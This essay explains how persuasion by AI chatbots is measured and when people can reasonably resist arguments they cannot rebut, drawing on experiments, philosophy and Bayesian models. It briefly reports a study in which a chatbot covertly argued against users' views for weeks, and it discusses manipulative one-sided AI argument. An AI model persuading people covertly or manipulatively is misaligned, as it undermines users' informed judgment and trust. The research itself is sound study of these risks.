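# Can AI persuasion be measured? Evidence on how well people resist arguments they cannot rebut

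## What it means to measure persuasion

Persuasion means changing what other people believe or favour by communicating with them. Psychologists have measured it for decades, mostly by having people read or hear a message and then asking for their opinion. In recent work the persuader is often a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write and converse. A chatbot is an LLM set up for conversation. It can argue for or against almost any policy in seconds, with more facts than a listener could check in an afternoon. Political scientists, psychologists and philosophers have all studied the subject, as has the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose researchers have worked on some of the largest experiments.

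Suppose a chatbot gives someone an argument against a view they hold, and they cannot answer it. To find out whether the person changes their mind, researchers must first decide what counts as a changed mind and how to detect one.

### Having no reply and being persuaded

A rebuttal is a reply that shows what is wrong with an argument. A person can lack a rebuttal without finding the argument convincing, and can find it convincing without accepting its conclusion. For example, a trick proof that 1 = 0 usually hides a division by zero. Someone who misses it will agree to every line and still believe that 1 is not 0. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl uses this case, along with the old paradoxes that seem to prove that nothing moves, to distinguish losing confidence in one's position from finding each step compelling and being unable to expose a flaw.

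This observation is at least as old as David Hume, who granted in *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy* that extreme sceptical doubts are hard or impossible to refute in the lecture room, but added that they "vanish like smoke" once people return to ordinary business. He wrote that the arguments of Berkeley, who held that material things exist only as perceptions in minds, "admit of no answer and produce no conviction". Burnham (2006) explains that Hume meant conviction in a psychological sense. Hume thought reason was perfectly capable of such scepticism, but that no human being could live by it.

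People also change their minds for reasons other than the quality of the argument. A listener may be persuaded because the speaker seems knowledgeable, or because the conclusion was already appealing. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, points out that a message can be full of reasons and still persuade because of something else, such as its fit with the listener's political values.

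To learn whether people have a rebuttal, researchers have to ask for one and judge it. They can ask people to rate how good the argument is, but to learn whether people have adopted the conclusion, they have to ask about the conclusion itself, before and after. The large chatbot experiments rely on this last measure. It is the right one for deciding whether minds changed, but a person's agreement with the conclusion can move ten points whether or not they had a good answer ready. Treating those experiments as evidence about *unanswerable* arguments therefore requires inferring that participants had no good answer. That inference is fairly reasonable, since few people can check a dozen unfamiliar claims in the middle of a chat.

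### Reasons, manipulation and what the argument is about

Whether a change counts as persuasion also depends on how it came about. McKenna starts from a textbook definition by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who defines persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person keeps some freedom. *Rational* persuasion must meet further conditions, which McKenna takes from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. The persuader must bring about the new attitude only by giving reasons, the other person must adopt it because they recognise some of those reasons, and the persuader must intend all of this.

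Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes accounts of it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery and as pressure. Each account leaves out something that most people would call manipulation. The trickery account, for example, excludes nagging, and the pressure account excludes misdirection. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers a working definition for AI. An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways that degrade their decision-making.

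El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes an even more awkward case, which he calls rational manipulation. The persuader argues for something they sincerely and justifiably believe, but deliberately leaves out a true fact because it might lead the listener to the opposite conclusion. Every sentence the listener hears could be accurate. A chatbot told to argue one side could easily produce something that looks much the same to the listener, whether or not it sincerely believes anything.

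Writers disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, while El-Sayed and colleagues use the word to cover manipulation too. The broader usage suits the experiments better because a before-and-after rating does not distinguish manipulation from giving reasons. A person's rating could rise from 40 to 52 because of good evidence or an invented statistic, and the data would be identical. Researchers have to check what the persuader said to tell which happened.

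An argument can also target different kinds of view, and a finding about one kind does not automatically carry over to the others. Take universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. "It would lead many people to stop working" is a factual belief, which evidence can bear on directly. "The government should introduce it" expresses a political attitude, meaning how far someone supports or opposes something. "It is wrong to leave anyone without enough to live on" is a moral judgment. McKenna notes that philosophers of persuasion mostly write about beliefs, while psychologists write about attitudes, which rest on some mixture of beliefs, feelings and past behaviour. An argument can therefore correct a belief without changing the attitude, because the attitude also rests on other things. In practice, the three kinds of view overlap. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little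 effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured attitudes to basic income by averaging answers to two items about the policy and a third on whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on, which is at least as much a moral question as a political one.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the experiments have the same basic design. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), each participant first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them a conversation partner. Some talked for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, while the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Afterwards, everyone rated the same proposal again.

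Random assignment does most of the work. If people chose their own partners, those who picked the persuasive chatbot might be the curious or the undecided, and they might have shifted anyway. When chance decides, the groups start out alike on average, even in respects that nobody thought to measure. The control conversation deals with another problem, which is that ratings drift. People think a little harder the second time they see a question, or misremember their first answer, or simply warm to a proposal they have now met twice. The control group drifts as well, so subtracting its change removes that part. The neutral topic also keeps the two experiences similar, since both groups have spent time typing to somebody. (Velez and colleagues had their control group discuss impressions of autumn.)

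The first rating makes the estimate more precise. People's opinions on a policy differ widely before the conversation, and that variation would hide a modest effect if researchers compared only final answers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, therefore used a three-item scale before and after each conversation and adjusted for each person's starting opinion. Between about 2% and 4% of participants quit after assignment, at slightly different rates across conditions. The uneven dropout matters because the people most irritated by a chatbot may be the ones who leave. When the researchers reran their analysis assuming that every quitter had kept their original opinion, the main results held.

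Both teams also preregistered their studies, meaning they filed a plan for the experiment and its main analyses in advance. A study with several outcomes and many subgroups will nearly always contain some striking difference by chance, and a public plan makes it harder to claim afterwards that the study was designed to find it. None of these precautions shows whether people answer to please the researcher, or whether they would act on the opinion they state.

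### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Two groups rate a policy from 0 to 100, where higher means more support.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Neutral conversation | 40 | 43 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is the change that the conversation caused, which excludes any drift that would have happened without it. That is 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points (pp), where one pp is one point on the 0 to 100 scale. Reporting 12 would wrongly attribute the 3 points of drift to the persuader.

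Other studies use five-point or seven-point scales, so to compare results, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers in a sample are spread. If the SD here is 25 points, the effect is 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36 SD. But the same nine-point shift would look much larger, at 0.6 SD, in a sample where people mostly agreed beforehand and the SD was only 15 points.

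Percentage points can also mislead, because they can describe either movement on a scale or a share of people. Velez and colleagues gave some participants a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which produced an effect of 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. When they recoded one item as a yes-or-no vote, counting neutral answers as "no", the same conversation moved the vote by 21 pp. All three figures are correct. The last is so large because anyone who goes from neutral to mild support takes a small step on the scale but changes sides in the vote.

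Suppose that only half of the people assigned to the persuasive conversation ever have it. Perhaps the others never open the chatbot or never raise the subject. If being assigned does nothing by itself, the half who were missed show no effect, and the average over everyone assigned is (9 + 0) ÷ 2 = 4.5 pp. The effect on those reached is still 9 pp, which researchers can recover by dividing the average by the share reached (4.5 ÷ 0.5 = 9). They should not simply compare the people who had the conversation with those who did not, because that discards the random assignment, and curious or talkative people may be more likely to have the conversation.

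For eight weeks, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot covertly argue against some users' views on basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. For many users, the topic never came up. The effect over everyone assigned was 0.034 SD. Assignment raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those reached was about twice as large, at 0.068 SD. The smaller estimate is more useful to a company asking how a hidden instruction would affect its whole user base, while the larger is more useful to someone asking how these conversations affect the people who have them.

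### What an average leaves out

The same average effect is consistent with very different facts about how stubborn people are. A nine-point average could mean that everyone moved about nine points, that one person in five moved 45 points while the other four didn't move, or that half the group moved 24 points towards the persuader and the other half moved 6 points away.

Breaking the results down by starting position helps somewhat. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 pp across all participants and 15.2 pp among those who initially disagreed with the proposal. Some of that gap is probably arithmetic, since a person who starts at 95 can move up only five points. Another approach is to count the people who cross the midpoint. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of a proposal's initial opponents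 supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. This is easier to picture than an average, but it counts a move from 48 to 52 the same as a move from 10 to 90, and some opponents would have crossed after a neutral conversation. Nobody can tell whether the AI changed a particular participant's mind, because nobody sees how that person would have answered after the neutral conversation.

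An easier method is to show people a message and ask how convincing it was, which measures perceived effectiveness rather than attitude change. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools seven studies whose outcomes include attitude change, behavioural intentions and perceived effectiveness, and cautions that perceived effectiveness may overstate success. An earlier meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 studies, after correcting for measurement error. The connection is real but loose, with the two sharing about a sixth of their variation.

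Even a strong correlation of this kind might not help to choose between arguments. It could arise because agreeable people both praise whatever they read and move towards its position, in which case the highest-rated argument need not be the one that persuades the most people. People may also rate an argument highly because it has just changed their minds. In the 2026 experiments, people rated the AI above human fundraisers on every persuasive technique in the questionnaire, but Hackenburg and colleagues cautioned that the high ratings might partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

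We can use these measures to examine the evidence on three questions. Do AI-generated arguments change people's views by more than the drift seen in a control group? Does it matter how well an argument supports its conclusion, apart from how convincing people find it? How hard are moral and political beliefs to shift, especially when the people who hold them have no replies left?

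## When it is reasonable to resist an argument you cannot rebut

A person who holds to their view when they cannot rebut an argument may be reasoning well, even if they look stubborn. Plausible arguments exist for many false conclusions, so anyone who accepted every argument they could not answer would end up believing whatever the most recent skilled persuader told them. How far to resist depends mostly on how easily the persuader could have made an equally good case for something false.

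### Giving up on judging arguments

The best-known informal defence of resistance is Scott Alexander's blog post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted in 2019). Psychologists speak of "learned helplessness" when animals and people stop trying after repeated failure, and Alexander applies the idea to evaluating arguments. When he was young he read pseudohistory, including Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, and found it so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read the rebuttals, they seemed devastating. The replies to them seemed just as good, and the same thing happened for several more rounds.

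He escaped by reading other cranks. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, but their theories could not all be true. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. All of them had more or less convinced him, so he concluded that his own sense of conviction about ancient history was worthless. He now sides with archaeology professors. If someone brings him a brilliant new theory of the early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

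Alexander resists arguments he cannot rebut when they are of a notoriously deceptive kind and in fields he knows little about. Nearly everywhere else, he trusts his own reasoning. He thinks less educated people need to resist such arguments more widely, because otherwise politicians, swindlers and smooth-talking partners could argue them into anything. So he sees sense in the common habit of refusing any belief that sounds "weird". But he admits that what sounds weird depends on where someone grew up, and that in some circles it is weird to say astrology doesn't work.

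Readers on the forum LessWrong raised objections in an early discussion, also titled *Epistemic learned helplessness*. One thought that an argument should compel belief only when people understand it, not when they merely can't counter it. That is sound advice for people who can tell the difference, but Alexander had presumably felt that he understood Velikovsky. Another reader complained that Alexander had skipped the important part, which is learning to filter good arguments from bad. Two other comments support his case. People known to be persuadable attract persuaders with bad motives, so the arguments they hear are worse than average. Contrarians with weak arguments rarely find an audience, so the contrarian arguments that most of us hear will seem strong whether or not they are right.

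### How far belief should move

Alexander calls his refusal "the correct Bayesian action". Bayesian reasoning means starting with a probability that a claim is true (the prior) and updating it to a new probability (the posterior) by comparing how likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Here the evidence is that somebody has produced an argument the listener cannot answer.

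Suppose that a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and that a peer, someone about as good at arguing as she is, sets out to defend it. If the claim is true, the peer has a 0.9 chance of finding an argument that she cannot answer. If it is false, the chance is 0.1. Bayes' theorem then gives

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

so her belief should jump from 10% to 50%. It may be easier to picture a hundred such claims, ten of them true. The peer finds unanswerable arguments for nine of the ten true claims and for nine of the ninety false ones, so half of the arguments she hears support something true.

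Suppose a far better arguer can make an unanswerable argument for 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. The listener then hears 63 such arguments, nine for true claims and 54 for false ones. Hearing one should raise her belief in the claim only to 9 ÷ 63, or about 14%.

| Who is arguing | Chance of an unanswerable argument if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards (from 10%) |
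|---|---|---|---|
| A peer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| A far better arguer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| An arguer who never fails | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The bottom row is Alexander's case. The listener learns nothing about the claim, because an arguer who can always produce an unanswerable argument would have produced one whether or not the claim was true. The middle row is probably more common, and there the right response is to move slightly toward the claim. "Stick with my prior" is close to that response but not identical.

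The same argument counts for less when it comes from a better debater, because a listener who cannot check it knows only that this debater managed to come up with it. If she can verify some of the premises herself, she has further evidence, and the table no longer describes her situation.

The number of arguments can also mislead a listener. In the middle row, each argument multiplies the odds on the claim by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). If she treated ten arguments from the same source as separate pieces of evidence, she would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, raising her probability for the claim from 10% to about 86%. That would be right only if the ten arguments were independent, and they may not be, because an arguer fluent enough to find one good argument for a false claim can probably find nine more.

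### Fantl's case for amateurs

Fantl, whose trick proof that 1 = 0 illustrated that people can have no reply to an argument without being persuaded by it, makes a bolder claim than Alexander's. He argues that people can still *know* something despite an "apparently flawless" argument against it. Such an argument is one that they have studied at length, in which every step seems compelling and they can find no flaw, and that would convince many people who had all the same evidence. This last condition excludes cases such as a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. He cannot explain the fingerprints, but he remembers committing the murder, and the people whom the fingerprints would convince do not share that memory.

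Someone with no scientific training may know that vaccines do not cause autism. Clever people have tried to show the opposite, often with methods she cannot assess, so she should expect that somewhere there is an argument she would find flawless. If she has knowledge despite expecting this, then meeting the argument is not much of a surprise and should not make much difference. Fantl quotes the philosopher Tom Kelly, who asks whether the best explanation is that her well-supported belief is false or that she has missed a mistake, which people do all the time. Kelly regards resisting the argument on these grounds as a modest sort of dogmatism, because it rests on a low opinion of one's own abilities.

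Fantl supports the point with Bayes' theorem, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose an amateur is 99% sure that an argument is misleading. She would find 60% of misleading arguments of this type flawless, and 90% of sound ones. If she finds this one flawless, her confidence should fall to about 98.5%. An expert who starts equally confident, but would find only 10% of the misleading arguments flawless, should drop to about 92%. An amateur's ignorance can therefore help her keep knowledge that an expert would lose.

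Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge after meeting an argument one cannot rebut, and Fantl, in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, defends the idea in reply. The arithmetic shows that an amateur's bafflement is weak evidence against her view. But it takes the 99% for granted, and an amateur who cannot judge the statistics against her view may be no better at judging the statistics in its favour. Fantl recognises this difficulty and limits his defence to people who are competent to assess the grounds for their belief, which excludes many political beliefs. For example, someone who thinks, because of an economic study, that a basic income would lead many people to stop working is relying on the same kind of evidence that the other side would use.

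Fantl also considers dismissing an argument because earlier arguments like it turned out to be wrong, but he gives up on this approach, at least for now. He finds it convincing to compare opponents of same-sex marriage, who appealed to the welfare of children, with the opponents of interracial marriage who had done the same, but he is not convinced when opponents of abortion compare the claim that a fetus is not fully human to old defences of slavery. He also warns that people tend to find flaws in whatever threatens their beliefs, including sound arguments, so spotting a flaw is often weak evidence too.

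### The Moorean reply

A related defence is named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by saying that here was a hand. Fantl, following the philosopher Jim Pryor, reads Moore as thinking it more certain that the hand existed than that the sceptic's premises were all true. The same reply can be used against any valid argument, because validity means only that nobody can consistently accept all the premises and reject the conclusion. It doesn't determine whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. If the conclusion is less credible than the denial of some premise, it is reasonable to reject that premise, even before working out what is wrong with it.

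It can be reasonable to resist an argument without being able to rebut any single step, because small doubts add up. Suppose a valid argument has ten independent premises, each 90% likely to be true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A listener who finds every premise likely could still reasonably think the conclusion is more likely false than true.

The Moorean reply works better for keeping a belief than for persuading others of it. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* (Melchior, 2024) argues that it is rational to accept a conclusion because of an argument only if one already believes enough of the premises. Someone who doubts their senses will not accept "here is a hand", so Moore cannot rationally persuade them. People who are wrong can also use the reply. A parent who feels certain that a vaccine harmed their child can reject a premise of any study that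 finds otherwise. Whether this is reasonable depends on how they became so certain, which the reply does not show.

### The dogmatism paradox

In 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke gave a lecture in Cambridge with an argument that seems to justify ignoring all contrary evidence. Gilbert Harman published a version of it the following year, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car. Suppose I know that my car is in the parking lot. If it is there, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading. So, the argument goes, when my reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a car just like mine being towed away, I can dismiss his report. I can also dismiss a phone call from the towing company and the empty space where I left the car, for the same reason.

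This reasoning obviously goes wrong somewhere, and Harman's explanation is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Before Doug speaks, I know that any such report would be misleading. Once he has spoken, I may no longer know where my car is, and if I don't, I have lost my grounds for dismissing him.

Kripke pointed out that a quick-thinking dogmatist can avoid this by making sure never to hear from Doug. Philosophers disagree about whether that is irrational. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering evidence is the best policy on average when it takes almost no time or effort, and Bob Beddor builds on this to argue that it is irrational to plan to avoid counterevidence. But gathering evidence does take time, and nobody has enough to hear out every case against everything they believe.

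Harman's solution also doesn't cover weak evidence. If I know that a coin is fair, a run of heads may not be enough to destroy my knowledge, yet it seems dogmatic to ignore the run completely. Rachel Fraser finds a similar problem in the work of Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher, who used tiny droplets to measure the charge of the electron and discounted drops whose results were too far from the plausible range. She considers this circular. The encyclopedia entry is less critical, and compares it to setting aside pieces that belong to a different jigsaw.

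Fantl answers the paradox by arguing that Doug's report is surprising, whereas an impressive argument against a controversial belief is not. Surprising evidence can destroy knowledge, but expected evidence usually doesn't. I find this mostly persuasive, but it depends on people being honest about what they expected. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that some cults and conspiracy theories are shielded from counterevidence because believers are required to ignore or reinterpret it. A believer who expects every objection to be a trick is never surprised by one, and so never has a reason to reconsider.

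### Why the source can matter more than the argument

For these reasons, it is sensible to ask who is arguing before asking how good the argument is. Dutilh Novaes, in *Can arguments change minds?*, thinks people generally do this, and describes three stages. A message must first get someone's attention. Then the person chooses whom to engage with, based largely on who seems competent and well disposed towards them. They weigh the content only at the third stage, so they may never consider an excellent argument from a source they distrust.

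Her first example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation known for picketing funerals with homophobic signs. She attended ordinary public schools and met plenty of people who disagreed with her, to little effect. In 2009 she joined Twitter to spread the church's message and got into long arguments about scripture with David Abitbol, a Jerusalem web designer, and others. She gradually came to like them, and she left the church in 2012. Derek Black, whose father founded the white supremacist website Stormfront, went to college in Florida, where other students ostracised Black when they learned of this. A few Jewish students instead invited Black to their Friday dinners. Black would cite a dozen studies on race and IQ, and the others would answer with 150 newer and better ones and explain the statistics. It took years, but Black publicly renounced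 white nationalism in 2013.

Dutilh Novaes chose these two people because they changed their minds, and we have mainly their own accounts of why. She concedes that the real cause could have been social, such as wanting to belong to a new group. She also says that trust and attention are necessary but not sufficient for arguments to work, and that people come to believe conspiracy theories in the same way, often after losing trust in governments, the press and scientists. Her cases show that exposure to contrary views was not enough to change Phelps-Roper's mind, but they cannot show how much the arguments contributed beyond the friendships.

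Trust also matters on Bayesian grounds. A friend who would admit that the evidence was poor is less likely to present a strong case for something false, which lowers the second probability in the table. Many premises are also reported facts that the listener has to take on someone's word. According to Melchior, a person who doubts that a source is reliable should suspend judgment about what it reports, and cannot settle the doubt by consulting the same source again. His example is a driver who decides that her fuel gauge is accurate by repeatedly reading it. Asking a chatbot whether its statistics are correct has much the same problem.

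In most chatbot experiments, researchers handle the first two stages by choosing the conversation partner and paying people for their attention. The results are therefore mostly evidence about the third stage, and could overstate how much the same arguments would affect people who were free to ignore them.

### What a one-sided persuader can achieve

However, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that wariness has limits, because a persuader can influence even a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no further information, the judge would acquit everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%.

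The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less informative investigation. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. For a hundred defendants, this gives:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the result points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 30 in 60. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she does what the prosecutor wants. So she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. She decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, the same number as if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone.

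The prosecutor has changed what the judge does without changing her average belief. Of 100 cases, she thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60 and impossible in the other 40, so her average belief is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as her prior. Before seeing the evidence, any Bayesian expects her posterior to equal her prior on average. If she could predict that the evidence would make her more confident on average, she ought to be more confident already.

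The model requires the prosecutor to report the full result honestly, but persuaders in ordinary life don't have to. In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2022) asked whether the model might help with persuasive AI. Eric Neyman answered that it assumes an expert who sticks to the truth, and that getting an AI to be truthful is the much bigger challenge.

Suppose the prosecutor secretly runs the test twice, independently, and shows the judge a result pointing to guilt if either run produces one. The share of innocent defendants who look guilty rises from 43% to 67%, or 47 people out of 70. A judge who knows about the trick realizes that only 30 of the 77 defendants who look guilty are guilty, and acquits them all. A judge who doesn't know still thinks each of the 77 is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts them all. Across all the cases, her average estimate of the probability of guilt is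 about 39%, although only 30% of the defendants are guilty.

One way to test whether people allow enough for one-sided selection is to have a persuader argue for a factual claim to some listeners and against it to others. Listeners who know they will hear only one side should expect a good case. They should move towards that side if the case is better than they expected and away from it if the case is worse, so on average they should not move. Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* that, whatever the truth is, a Bayesian's expected belief in it after seeing the evidence is never lower than before. So if the claim is true, hearing the case against it should not, on average, reduce belief in it. If each group moves towards the side it heard, one group has moved away from the truth, and its members have not discounted enough for the persuader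 having chosen a side before finding arguments.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is among the studies that have run comparisons close to this one, but any such test has limits. A single topic proves little, because the theorem concerns averages over many cases and strong evidence sometimes exists for a false claim. The theorem also assumes that listeners know how the persuader chose the evidence, but someone may reasonably mistake a chatbot for a neutral source. It doesn't apply neatly to political attitudes either, because there may be no true answer to whether the government should introduce a basic income.

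The mistake could simply be treating a far better arguer as a peer. In the earlier example, a listener who did this would move her belief to 50% whenever she heard an argument she couldn't answer, and to about 1% when the arguer came up with nothing. Her average belief across the hundred claims would be about 32%, although only ten of them are true.

### The cost of never moving

Ignoring all unanswerable arguments would be simpler, but it would also block true corrections. In the same example, a listener who ignores her peer dismisses nine arguments for true claims and nine for false ones, which is a poor result if she cares at all about having true beliefs. If she ignores the far better arguer, she still misses nine truths but avoids 54 falsehoods. Resistance makes more sense in the second case, but one of the truths she misses could be an accurate explanation of why a medicine she takes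 is dangerous.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people might become generally more "epistemically stubborn" once AI can argue for any view better than humans can. This would be reasonable for each person but could leave everyone worse off, since new discoveries also reach most of us as arguments we cannot check. Alexander is glad that some people never learn helplessness. He thinks they are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can notice when something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

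He also says that doctors ignore most exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, and wait for institutions that specialise in sifting the evidence to tell them which lessons to draw. Other people can similarly defer to a body they have reason to trust, or check a few of the facts. Suppose the far better arguer's arguments always pass a check when the claim is true, but only a third of the time when it is false. 27 of the 63 unanswerable arguments would then remain, nine of them for true claims, and the listener could reasonably raise her belief from 10% to 33%.

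## What earlier experiments found about argument quality and arguing back

Checking an argument takes effort, and nobody makes that effort for every message. In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built a theory of persuasion around this fact and called it the elaboration likelihood model (ELM). "Elaboration" means thinking about the issue and the arguments. People do more of it when the outcome affects them, when they know the subject, and when nothing distracts them. According to the model, people who think hard are persuaded mainly by the arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. People who barely think rely more on simple cues such as the speaker's credentials, which is the peripheral route. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and most listening falls somewhere between them.

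### An exam for final-year students

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played a recorded speech to 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, who thought they were rating it for broadcast. The speaker proposed that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. Half of the students read that the change might come the following year, and the other half read that it would come in ten years, after they had left. Half believed the speech was based on a report by a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and the other half believed it was based on a report by a high school class.

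The researchers also varied the strength of the arguments. Half of the students heard eight strong ones, including a claim that these exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The others heard eight weak ones, including a claim that a friend of the author's had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The table gives each group's average support for the exam, in units of roughly one standard deviation.

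| | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, non-expert source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to sit the exam, those who heard strong arguments supported it about 1.1 units more than those who heard weak ones. The gap was only about 0.3 among students who would never sit it because it was ten years off. An expert source made more difference to this second group, adding about 0.7 to their support, compared with 0.1 in the first group.

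Eighteen other students who heard no speech averaged −0.18. Only two of the eight groups differed reliably from them, and both had heard strong arguments about an exam they might face. Every group that heard weak arguments from the high school class averaged below −0.18, though not by enough to rule out chance. So part of the large gap between strong and weak arguments may be due to weak arguments turning students against the proposal.

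The effects of arguments and credentials were also hard to separate. Students who heard the strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, compared with 4.9 among those who heard the weak ones. Naming the expert source raised that rating only from 5.7 to 6.8. Some students may have believed the strong speech because it made the speaker seem competent.

Chaiken (1980) found that students with a stake in the issue changed their opinions more after hearing six arguments than after two, while students without a stake responded to how likable the speaker was. Petty and colleagues objected that a listener can notice that a speaker has many arguments without evaluating any of them. The same problem comes up with chatbots that include many facts in their messages.

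People with a stake in an issue do not always judge arguments about it fairly, either. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, describes the evidence on this as unstable. It reports two experiments that give some support to the idea that a personal stake makes people less biased only when they have few existing thoughts about the topic. Findings from students, few of whom had a settled position on comprehensive exams, may therefore not apply to immigration, on which many people do have one.

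### What made the strong arguments strong

Petty and colleagues chose their arguments by testing them on other students. The strong ones had drawn mostly favourable thoughts, and the weak ones mostly objections. In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe objects that this defines the quality of an argument by its effect on people. Elsewhere he compared discovering that strong arguments persuade attentive listeners to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. In 1995, he and Sally Jackson further argued that if attentive listeners had not preferred the strong arguments, the researchers could have concluded that they had picked the wrong arguments.

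I think the circularity is only partial, because the model also predicts that the gap between strong and weak arguments will shrink when listeners have no stake in the outcome. That prediction could have failed, but it held. The experiment does not show that people respond to how well an argument supports its conclusion, though, because the researchers didn't select arguments on that basis.

In *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020), Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders examined the weak arguments that researchers had used. They found that some pointed to consequences that were irrelevant to the audience, and others to consequences that were undesirable, which made them arguments for the other side. For example, one of Petty and Cacioppo's weak arguments for the exam was that it would make students more anxious. A student who hears this could turn against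 the exam without spotting a flaw in the reasoning.

Charles Areni and Richard Lutz had suggested in 1988 that argument quality mixes two things: how well an argument for a policy shows that some consequence is likely, and how desirable that consequence is. When they had people rate Petty and Cacioppo's arguments, the strong and weak sets differed in desirability but not in likelihood.

van Enschot-van Dijk, Hustinx and Hoeken, in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), checked the same material against an independent standard. Two judges analysed eighteen arguments with a set of questions from argumentation theory, such as whether some other explanation of the evidence was plausible. About 25% of the answers counted against the weak arguments and 3% against the strong ones. The weak arguments did worse on likelihood as well as desirability,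 so Areni and Lutz's raters had apparently missed real flaws.

The same team then ran an experiment in which only likelihood varied. Sixty students in Nijmegen read about a proposal to introduce an oral exam for graduates, either at their own university the following year or at another university in about ten years. Everyone read that the exam had raised grades by 34% elsewhere. In the weak version, that university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period, which might explain the rise just as well. Everyone also read that graduates who took the exam earned higher starting salaries, but the weak version based this claim on a single hotel and catering school.

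The students who read the flawed arguments liked the exam just as much as the others, even when it might apply to them. They wrote down 302 favourable or unfavourable thoughts about the message, and only two mentioned the flaws. With 15 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on attitudes. It is harder to dismiss how rarely the students mentioned the flaws, since these were in plain view and pilot tests had checked whether readers noticed them.

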